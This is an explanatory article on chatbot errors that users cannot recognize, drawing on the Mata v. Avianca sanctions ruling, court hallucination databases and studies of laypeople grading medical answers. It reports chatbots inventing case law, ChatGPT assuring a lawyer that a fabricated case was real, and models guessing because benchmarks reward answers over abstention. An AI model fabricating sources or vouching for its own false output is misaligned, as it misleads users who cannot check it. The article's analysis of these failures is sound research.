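# Plausible chatbot errors that users cannot recognize as wrong

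## What is a plausible error, and when can a user recognize one?

A plausible error is a wrong or dangerously incomplete chatbot answer that gives the reader no sign that it is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Many of their answers are right, and some of the wrong ones are easy to spot.

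In an invented example, a man who takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol tablet, gets a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin to treat a chest infection. He asks a chatbot whether he can keep taking the simvastatin. The chatbot says yes, because one medicine fights bacteria and the other lowers cholesterol. It adds that he should take both with water and finish the antibiotic even if he feels better. The advice is clear and most of it is correct, but the answer to his question is wrong. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, which then builds up in the blood and can destroy muscle tissue. The usual instruction is to stop simvastatin until the antibiotic course is over.

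A pharmacist would catch this error at the word "yes", but the patient would not. Both read the same words, so an answer's plausibility depends partly on who reads it. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) goes further. In that study, people graded answers from several anonymized models over three rounds, and the paper concludes that model and reader produce the error together. That seems too strong, since clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels whoever is reading. But whether the error is noticed does depend on the reader, and the study is good evidence for this because, as the tasks grew denser, the graders relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers.

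Competence, meaning the knowledge needed to judge whether a particular answer is right, varies with the question as well as the person. A pharmacist, for example, is a layperson when she asks about her lease.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. The novice cannot assess some esoteric statements because he does not know the vocabulary. He understands others but still cannot assess them, and chatbots mostly produce this second kind. A patient reading a page of pharmacology would at least sense that he could not judge it, but he would not have that sense when reading a friendly paragraph about two medicines doing different jobs.

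### Four types of plausible error

The same two medicines can illustrate each type.

- Fabricated source: the reply cites a 2019 trial that found the combination safe, and no such trial exists.
- Misdescribed source: the reply cites the real simvastatin leaflet as permitting the combination, which the leaflet in fact rules out.
- False claim in an otherwise correct answer: the dose, the timing and the advice to finish the course are right, and "you can take both" is wrong.
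- Omission: every sentence about clarithromycin is true, and none of them mentions stopping simvastatin.

The usual word for a model's false statements is "hallucination", which fits the first three types reasonably well but does not fit omission. Someone who checked an incomplete answer sentence by sentence would find nothing false. Some omissions also can't be detected from the question and answer alone. If the man never mentions his cholesterol tablet, an accurate account of clarithromycin leaves out the one thing he needs to know, and even a pharmacist reading the exchange would have to ask what else he takes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, excludes such cases from its definition of error. Its example is a user who asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones.

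### Four ways to recognize one

Users can recognize an error most easily when they already know roughly what the answer should be. In September 2025 the news site Futurism reported on a Reddit post by a user who had asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, for the size of various national economies. It gave a figure for Poland of more than two trillion dollars, about twice the International Monetary Fund's. The user noticed only because some of the numbers looked far too high, and wondered how many other wrong answers they had failed to check. This is one person's account, but it shows how rough prior knowledge can expose an error of about 100 per cent. The same knowledge would probably not have exposed an error of 15 per cent.

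A reader with no knowledge of the subject can still notice a contradiction within an answer, such as a total that does not match its parts. This works only if the answer contains statements that conflict, which is less likely when the answer is short. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Comparing the three answers shows that at least two are wrong, but a user who asks only once has nothing to compare.

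An outside check means comparing the answer with an independent source, such as a medicine's leaflet, a pharmacist or a database of court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, the opposing lawyers looked for the decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The source must actually be independent. Goldman points out that a second and third person who repeat a rumour add no support for it if they both heard it from the first. The same is true of three web pages that copied one mistake.

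The remaining way to recognize an error is by the consequences of acting on the answer. Sometimes these are quick and unmistakable, as when a recommended restaurant turns out to have closed. They are less clear for the man with the chest infection, because the infection is an obvious explanation for any muscle aches, and if he has none, the advice will look sound.

The table pairs each of the four ways with each of the four types. Its entries are inferred from what each type consists of and are not measured detection rates.

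| | Fabricated source | Misdescribed source | False claim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | If the reader knows the literature well | If the reader has read the source | If the reader knows the fact, at least roughly | If the reader knows what ought to be there |
| Contradiction within the answer | Rarely, for instance through an impossible date | If the answer also quotes the source | If another sentence conflicts with it | Almost never |
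| Outside check | Usually, and a search may be enough | Yes, but someone has to read and understand the source | Yes, if a reliable reference covers the point | Only if the check goes beyond what the answer mentions |
| Consequences | If someone else later looks for the source | If someone else later reads the source | If the effect is quick and has no other likely cause | Sometimes, often after the harm |

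Omissions are the hardest of these errors for a user to recognize. With the other types, the user has a sentence or reference to look up, but to find an omission, they have to search for something without knowing what it is.

### Answers as credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, whose quality a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after use. Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. Benner (2004), in *Quality Ambiguity and the Market Mechanism for Credence Goods*, observes that buyers of credence goods must rely on trust instead of their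 own examination.

A chatbot's answer can fall into any of these classes. The Polish figure was a search good for a reader with some idea of the country's economy. Wrong opening hours are an experience good. For most patients the reply about simvastatin is a credence good, because what happens to them afterwards is little evidence of whether the reply was right. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives two similar examples. A patient who loses a healthy appendix feels just as well as one who needed the operation, and a toothache does not prove that the dentist overlooked something at the last check-up.

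The class also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that people who are better able to judge medical advice have fewer operations partly because of what they know. Knowledge may not explain the whole gap, since doctors' families may also differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

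The same article opens with the folk wisdom of asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part proves that he changed something, but only a customer who knows how to inspect it can tell whether it needed changing. Asking a chatbot for its sources works in much the same way. A working link proves that the chatbot did not invent the source, but only a reader who can understand the source can tell whether it supports the claim.

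The analogy with credence goods is limited because the literature on them is largely about fraud, where the seller knows what the customer needs and profits from pretending otherwise. Its remedies (liability, or separating doctors from pharmacies) target the seller's incentives. But the exchange about simvastatin need not involve any cheating, since the patient doesn't know the answer and there may be nobody else involved who does. Economists have begun to run experiments on credence goods markets that include generative AI, as in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025).

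### Why the falsehoods are fluent

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Larger models make fewer spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If the date appeared once or never in the training text, the model has nothing to generalize from, yet to imitate the text well it must still produce a date where the sentence needs one. Under the paper's assumptions, a model fresh from pretraining should be wrong about at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

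Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, the scores per hundred questions are −51 for o4-mini and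 −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a similar penalty in the question itself. For a chosen threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

The bound on pretraining is a theorem. The claim about tests applies less directly to actual products, because it shows what a model should do to maximize its score, and how much of a given chatbot's behaviour comes from that pressure has to be measured. One later experiment fits the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for replying "I don't know", and on mathematics problems a moderate reward cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.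 The systems in the 2025 comparisons are old by now, and only experts can count how often their successors err on expert-level questions. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) still find plausible errors in state-of-the-art models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument that *Nature* published in May.

If the theory is right, the errors that fade first are the ones that break a pattern, and users can often spot those themselves. In the spring of 2025, for example, several chatbots miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a mistake any reader can see, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was already getting it right. Rare and arbitrary facts are harder for models to learn, and readers are also least likely to know them, which is presumably why they ask. As error rates fall, the remaining errors could therefore be harder for lay users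 to spot. This is an inference from the theory, and testing it would require experts to grade answers from successive models.

### Crowd probing

Crowd probing is when many members of the public try out a released chatbot, whether or not they think of it as testing, and report what goes wrong. Researchers have studied similar practices. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) reviews work on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users notice a problem in routine use and spontaneously get together to test for bias, sometimes where expert audits have failed. *WeAudit* (2025) credits users' lived experience and their habit of building on one another's findings. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) describes a rise in users and communities who identify harms themselves, but adds that existing audits can miss harms that arise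 from how people interact with personalized tools.

These successes mostly concern biased and offensive behaviour, which the people affected can recognize without looking anything up. Lived experience is real knowledge, but years of taking simvastatin do not teach a patient which antibiotics block which enzymes. Pharmacists know this, but they have little reason to ask a chatbot about it. The patient who does ask cannot judge the answer, and if he reports anything, he will probably say it was helpful. This leaves open which errors crowd probing can reveal and what it would take to find the others.

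## How did invented court cases come to light?

Courts have exposed many plausible chatbot errors, mostly without needing special knowledge of chatbots. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving AI-hallucinated material, typically a citation to a court case that does not exist.

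In the United States, Britain and other countries whose law builds on earlier judgments, lawyers support their arguments by citing past decisions. A citation gives the names of the parties and where the decision is published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. A language model easily learns this format, but which case appears on that page is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in the previous section.

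### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had suspended that deadline, and they needed earlier decisions to support this. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), reconstructed how they got them.

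Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had litigated for about thirty years, always in state courts. His firm used a research service called Fastcase, which gave it only limited access to federal cases, and had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. It replied that it does, but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. All the prompts Castel quotes ask for material on one side of the question.

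Schwartz had a professional duty to check his sources, but he was close to a layperson on the bankruptcy issue, which his own side's brief later described as completely unfamiliar to him. He could still have caught the error before anyone else saw it, because he knew of free websites where anybody can enter a citation and read the decision. At some stage he looked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it, though his testimony leaves open whether this was before the first filing or only before a later one. He told himself that the case might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to get hold of. He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may have reassured him about the rest.

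Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, which they filed on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked it for flow and large grammatical errors but did not look at any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz after working with him for more than twenty-five years. But he knew that Schwartz did not practise federal law, which was reason enough to look up at least one citation.

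Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. They listed seven by name. They did not mention ChatGPT or anything odd about the writing. LoDuca forwarded their reply unread to Schwartz, who read it and still did not withdraw the brief.

The court then ran its own search, also without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz prepared the response, which contained purported copies or excerpts of eight, with an explanation that the texts might be incomplete because an unnamed "online database" made nothing more available. The invented decisions were all excerpts. According to the affidavit, LoDuca had been unable to locate the ninth case.

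By this point, any lawyer who read the excerpts could have known the cases were fake. *Varghese* begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese after an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the text ends abruptly without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent. The clerk of the court that supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that nobody of that name had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010.

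Schwartz, however, said the cases had convinced him because they had captions, judges from the right courts, detailed facts and analysis that sounded authentic. They do look that way at a glance, but Schwartz and LoDuca had enough training to see that *Varghese* made no sense. *Mata* therefore suggests that plausibility depends on how closely people read, as well as on what they know.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he said that the reply had misled him, which implied that he had asked before filing. In June he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was not real. Castel counted the conflicting accounts against him. Either way, asking ChatGPT was useless as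 a check because the answer came from the same source as the error.

The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced bogus cases, and they eventually acknowledged that six decisions were invented. On 22 June Castel imposed a 5,000 dollar penalty on the two men and their firm jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of a decision. The penalty was mainly for what they did after the warnings. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

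Somebody who had a reason to check found the error only two weeks after the filing, but the admission took 85 days.

### How many cases courts have found

*Mata* was the first widely publicized case, but Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists four earlier entries from 2023. In one, an Australian appeal court found on 8 May that the authorities cited by a man representing himself were fictitious.

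Lawyers kept making similar mistakes after *Mata*, although the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had expected the publicity to prevent them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's list and counted the American entries that involve a lawyer, finding 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Some of the jump in 2025 may come from how Charlotin collects cases, since he only started the database in April of that year and decisions from earlier years are probably harder to find.

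Charlotin generally includes a decision in the database only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. There are exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments.

Charlotin's list had 116 cases from 12 countries when Willison saw it in late May 2025, and about 712 by December. It had 979 when its newest entry dated from 26 January 2026, and Charlotin gave a figure of 1,455 on 17 May. Vaquill found 2,184 cases as of 10 October, and Robert gave a figure of 2,334 six weeks later. A Canadian count found 211 invented cases in 111 decisions. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations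 Tracker*).

Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that lawyers account for more than 800 of over 2,000 decisions worldwide. These shares are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings of either kind used a chatbot.

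Some of the lawyers may not have thought they were using a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in *The Guardian* about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to mid-December 2025 found that the tools involved included the writing aid Grammarly.

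Robert also reports an apparent decline. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly counts go by date of decision, subtracting the last two quarters from the total leaves 1,841 decisions dated before July. But freeCodeCamp reported only 1,633 in the database in late June. On these figures, Charlotin found about 200 of the earlier decisions after that report, more than twice the drop between the first quarter and the third. He will presumably find more from the third quarter too. Lawyers may also have started looking up citations before they file, which would lower the count even if chatbots invented as many cases as before.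 Better models are a reasonable explanation for the decline, but the quarterly figures are not enough to rule out these others.

### Why courts catch them

Avianca's lawyers stood to win if the cases cited for Mata turned out to be worthless. Opposing lawyers routinely have this motive to check citations, and the rewards can be large. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, another New York case, 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist. In February 2026, the court entered a default judgment, which ends a case without a trial, and in October it added an award of legal fees.

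People with a motive to check a citation could do so because published decisions are kept in indexed collections, and a citation points to one place in them. Checking that a case exists therefore takes no legal knowledge. An office assistant can find out whether *Varghese* appears where its citation puts it without knowing the law needed to judge whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free citation lookup, and its tool for developers checks against more than 18 million citations.

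When a brief contains several invented cases, checking only a few can expose one. In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases were invented, so an opponent who looked up five at random would have had about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one is usually enough to make people check the rest.

A missing case proves little unless the register is nearly complete. Some decisions are unpublished or hard to obtain, so Schwartz's excuses for *Varghese* could have been true of another case. They made no sense for one with a *Federal Reporter* citation, because any case with that citation has by definition been published. People needed a little legal knowledge to see that the failed search was conclusive.

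Court filings also have trained readers with a duty to check them. American federal rules require whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law first, and the judge has to understand the cited decisions to rule. If the lawyers on both sides miss an invented case, the judge may still find it.

Opposing lawyers and judges cannot always be relied on to expose invented cases. Currier (2026) quotes an *ABA Journal* report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in their opponents' filings. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a dissenting judge of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, complained of an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations, while the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Charlotin also lists a case from Andhra Pradesh, India,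 in which a judge was the party using AI.

Finally, courts publish their rulings. Schwartz's mistake is on record with dates, prompts and the text of *Varghese*, and Charlotin's count depends on thousands of such rulings. Other people can also learn from a ruling what to look for, although even the offender does not always change his behaviour. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts the *LeTennier* appeal, in which a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate.

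The rulings are less useful to chatbot developers. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found only 117 that name a tool. Most of the rest list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A court needs to know that a cited case does not exist, but it can usually decide how to respond without knowing which model and version produced the citation.

A patient who asks a chatbot about simvastatin has no opponent who gains by proving the answer wrong, no index to search that would expose a false "yes", and usually no pharmacist reading along. Even in court, such checks work best against invented sources.

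### Real cases, wrongly described

A misdescribed source is much harder to catch than an invented one, because the case turns up in a search, and someone has to read the decision to find the error. *Mata* is remembered almost entirely for its invented cases, but Charlotin counts seven misrepresented cases in it alongside ten invented ones. Castel noted in a footnote that only one of the real decisions in the brief fully supported the point Schwartz cited it for, and one more did so in part.

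Invented cases and misdescribed real ones call for different checks, and *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, decided in September 2026, distinguishes between them. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives figures from the company LawDistrict on 3,609 documented errors. Of these, 53 per cent were fabricated citations, 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. These percentages cover only the errors that somebody noticed. If an invented case is twice as likely to be noticed as a misdescribed one, the two would be about equally common in filings. If it is four times as likely, misdescribed cases would be about twice as common. Nobody has measured how much the likelihood differs, but it seems very unlikely to be the same for both.

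Deleting an invented citation can leave the error in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law. The court called this a coverup. A lawyer could do the same thing innocently before filing, by looking up each citation, cutting the ones that can't be found and keeping the surrounding sentences. Any false claims that remained would be harder for an opponent to catch, because the easily checked citations would be gone.

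Researchers have to ask a tool questions and grade its answers to learn how often it errs, as opposed to how often its users get caught. Magesh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination-Free?* for legal research products that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that the study found rates of 17 to 33 per cent. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin reviewed the vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

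Those rates come from older systems and should not be applied to current ones, but the problem persists. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology providers.

A newer test comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks gives no error rates, and Harvey, as a vendor, has an interest in the result. A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, will catch reliance on an overturned one, but no citation check will find a dropped argument. Catching that or a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows both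 the client and the case.

Opposing lawyers have a motive to expose only the errors that hurt their own side. Avianca's lawyers challenged the invented cases because those cases hurt Avianca. If ChatGPT had instead led Schwartz, the plaintiff's lawyer, to give up a good argument, Avianca would have benefited and its lawyers would have had no reason to mention the error.

### Errors that no court sees

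Many filings probably get little scrutiny. Some lawsuits settle before anyone has to answer the brief, and in others neither side can afford much research. Even when a court becomes suspicious, it may not investigate. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas warned the plaintiff in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, who had no lawyer, without establishing whether the brief contained anything invented. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking program, which flagged at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

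Many court filings appear to use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from county courts in four American states. In Santa Clara County, California, almost none of the complaints from 2022 looked AI-assisted, but over a third of those examined from 2026 did. The estimate depends heavily on method, since one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detector against filings from Charlotin's database and describe the result as conservative.

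If the estimate is even roughly right, Charlotin's 2,334 cases come from a tiny fraction of AI-assisted filings. This is consistent with his view that hallucinations are not a major problem in court, but also with most errors passing unnoticed. Telling the two apart would require checking a random sample of filings, including unchallenged ones.

Most legal questions never lead to a court filing. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit to pay for ordinary repainting, where the law forbids this. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that he may, she will probably let the matter drop, and the landlord, who keeps the money, has no reason to correct her. If the chatbot errs in her favor and tells her that she can stop paying rent until he returns the deposit, she will hear from his lawyer within weeks.

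## Can patients tell when medical answers are wrong?

Patients usually have to catch a chatbot's errors themselves. Researchers test how often they do by showing people medical answers of known quality and asking what they think of them. The results vary widely. In one experiment, participants rejected about one in eight of the answers that doctors had marked down. In another, more than three quarters of participants rejected a piece of bad advice about heartburn.

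### Answers that doctors had graded

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, and put them to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four doctors then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their grades, 56 per cent of the answers counted as high-accuracy and 44 per cent as low-accuracy.

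The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 laypeople each. In the second, participants read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written it. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers. Participants said whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
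|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trusted it | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers valid, and they were about as willing to follow them as any others. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. The doctors' answers scored worst in every row, possibly because they were hard to read. The published examples include terse notes full of typos, and participants said they understood the doctors' answers least.

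One of those examples shows why a layperson might prefer the wrong answer. Somebody asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Lung reduction surgery treats emphysema, a different condition with nearly the same name, so the suggestion sounds sensible to someone who does not know the difference.

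The 87 per cent probably overstates how many wrong answers people accepted, because some answers in the low-accuracy group may have been only doubtful, or even acceptable. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" went into that group. The doctors who graded the answers knew that they came from an AI. When six other doctors graded the same material without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers.

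GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its 44 per cent is no guide to how often current chatbots err. The finding about readers is probably less outdated, although people have had much more practice with chatbots since then.

### Which errors people caught

For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Each participant read 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, three on each of five common health problems. The researchers had an AI tool write the exchanges, ten with accurate advice and five with deliberately inaccurate advice. Participants said how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice and that they would seek a second opinion.

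The table gives their reactions to the five wrong answers. The last column is an average on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Wrong answer about | Wording | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |
| Rash | Confident | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
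| Chest pain | Tentative | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% | 3.71 |

Across all five, participants called the wrong advice inaccurate 58 per cent of the time and accurate 23 per cent. They also called accurate advice inaccurate 14 per cent of the time, so general suspicion probably explains some of their rejections of the wrong advice.

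Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people catch false reassurance more easily when they know a condition is dangerous, such as chest pain or a child's fever, than when it is ambiguous, such as heartburn. The result for fever fits this, but chest pain was one of the two errors that people missed most often, and heartburn was the one they caught most often.

The content of the answers seems a better explanation. The wrong answer about heartburn included the advice to "just ignore it" and the claim that heartburn is never dangerous. A reader can reject that without knowing anything about heartburn, because almost any symptom can sometimes be dangerous. The wrong answer about the headache was that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", with advice to rest and drink water. Most people have had a headache for one of those reasons, and the advice does no harm in itself. To see the problem,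 the reader has to know that a headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of something serious.

The "probably" in that answer may have been correct, since many such headaches are harmless. The answer was dangerous because it did not mention the other possibilities or when to get help. This makes the error close to an omission, which is harder to reject than a false statement.

Tentative wording may also have helped errors go unnoticed, since the two most-missed errors had it and the other three did not. But five answers are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of topic and content, which all varied together. Participants also barely noticed the intended difference in tone. On the seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's confidence between 3.92 and 4.27 for the five wrong answers and between 4.82 and 5.84 for the ten accurate ones, regardless of wording. Perhaps participants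 thought the chatbot sounded more confident when they already believed its answer.

Disclaimers, such as a line saying that the advice does not replace a doctor's opinion, had no consistent effect on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from 50 to 89 per cent across the seven exchanges with a disclaimer. It was 88 per cent for each of the wrong answers about chest pain and the rash, which had no disclaimer.

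That last figure makes the chest-pain result less alarming. Only 42 per cent called the advice inaccurate, but more than twice as many said they would check it with somebody. Checking would protect them only if they did it soon enough, since someone having a heart attack can't wait until next week for an appointment.

Participants' age, gender, previous use of chatbots and confidence in their own understanding of health information made no significant difference to how much they trusted the advice. These results do not show whether medical knowledge helps, because the survey did not ask about education or profession, and the analysis tested whether some groups were more trusting overall. A group could have average overall trust and still be much better at telling good advice from bad.

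The survey has other weaknesses. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without having a clinician check. All participants also saw the exchanges in the same order. If that order followed the numbering, they read that chest pain could be a heart attack immediately before the wrong answer about chest pain. A real user would normally see only one of these answers and would not be asked whether it was accurate. Both differences suggest that people would catch fewer errors in ordinary use.

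The kind of wrong answers used may also explain much of the difference in detection rates between the two studies. GPT-3 made its errors when answering real questions, some of them quite specialized. The errors in the later survey came from a request for inaccurate advice about familiar symptoms, which tends to produce statements like "never dangerous." The lower detection rate in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues is probably the better guide to how often people recognize errors that chatbots make unprompted, despite the doubts about the experiment's grading.

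### Missing symptoms and unused advice

Patients can also end up believing something wrong when the chatbot was capable of giving them the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a randomized trial that makes it possible to distinguish some of the causes.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people living in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for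 most was an internet search or their own knowledge. All participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69 per cent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

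The drop from 95 to 69 per cent seems to come largely from how people described their symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often do not know which ones matter. Without such information, even a careful answer can be wrong for the patient, as with the man who never mentioned his simvastatin.

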